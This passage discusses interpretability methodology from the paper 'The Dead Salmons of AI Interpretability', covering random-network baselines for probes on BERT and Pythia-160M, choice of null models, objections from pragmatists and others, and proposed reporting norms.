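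Sentiment probes on every layer of the trained BERT model clearly beat random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of the model, although the gap widened in later layers. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The other layers do contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the word vectors and survives random processing.

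A third experiment used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the blocks above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location, and a probe after the random blocks still explained about 38 percent. The final trained layers did significantly better than the random-block baseline, by about 25 standard deviations. But the word vectors alone scored about 100 standard deviations above random guessing, so most of the apparent map of the world did not require the trained blocks.

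What a pass means depends on the null model. Randomizing everything except the word vectors tests what the later blocks add, while randomizing everything tests the effect of training as a whole. Researchers can also rotate the activations at random or use a partly trained checkpoint. The paper calls correcting dead salmons "a low bar", and none of these controls shows that an explanation is the only one that fits.

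### Objections and reporting norms

Some researchers expect better methods to remove these faults one at a time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues in response that many of the proposed fixes, including random baselines and limits on the flexibility of probes, are already statistical remedies, and that recognizing them as statistical would help people apply them consistently. It also argues that researchers who believe a network implements one true algorithm still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. A preference for simple explanations may not be enough, since two equally simple circuits can fit equally well.

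Others would treat explanations as descriptive statistics that summarise the function a model computes. The paper accepts this for questions about observed behaviour. But a claim that a component carries out a particular step implies a prediction about what will happen if someone changes the component.

Pragmatists, such as the Google DeepMind team that turned towards practical tasks, judge an explanation by whether it is useful. The paper has the same aim but warns that a practical benchmark can also mislead if it has no null model and no measure of uncertainty. The 2025 probing studies addressed part of this problem by including strong simple baselines, which showed how much of a score could be achieved without a sparse autoencoder.

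The paper's reporting rules follow from these replies. Researchers should specify the behaviour and inputs they want to explain, and which kinds of explanation they considered. They should report how well the best explanation fits, which null models it beats, which alternatives remain, and how much the result varies across datasets and random seeds. Several of the controls take little compute, since rotating activations or shuffling labels doesn't require retraining the model. The rules do not apply to exploratory work or to studies of what people understand from an explanation.

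*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in a journal in September 2025, sets out a wider research programme. Its co-authors include Casper and Atticus Geiger, whose search method was at the centre of the dispute about patching. It describes the field's purpose as understanding the mechanisms behind networks' capabilities in order to achieve concrete goals. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is narrower and more prescriptive, with a specific test and a list of things to report.

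"Towards Monosemanticity" included a random network in 2023, and Korznikov and colleagues recommended three random baselines in 2026, but individual papers, especially conspicuous ones, can't show how far such norms have spread. Measuring the change would require sampling papers from each year and counting how many report a random baseline. Baselines reported beside the main result should be counted separately from those in an appendix.
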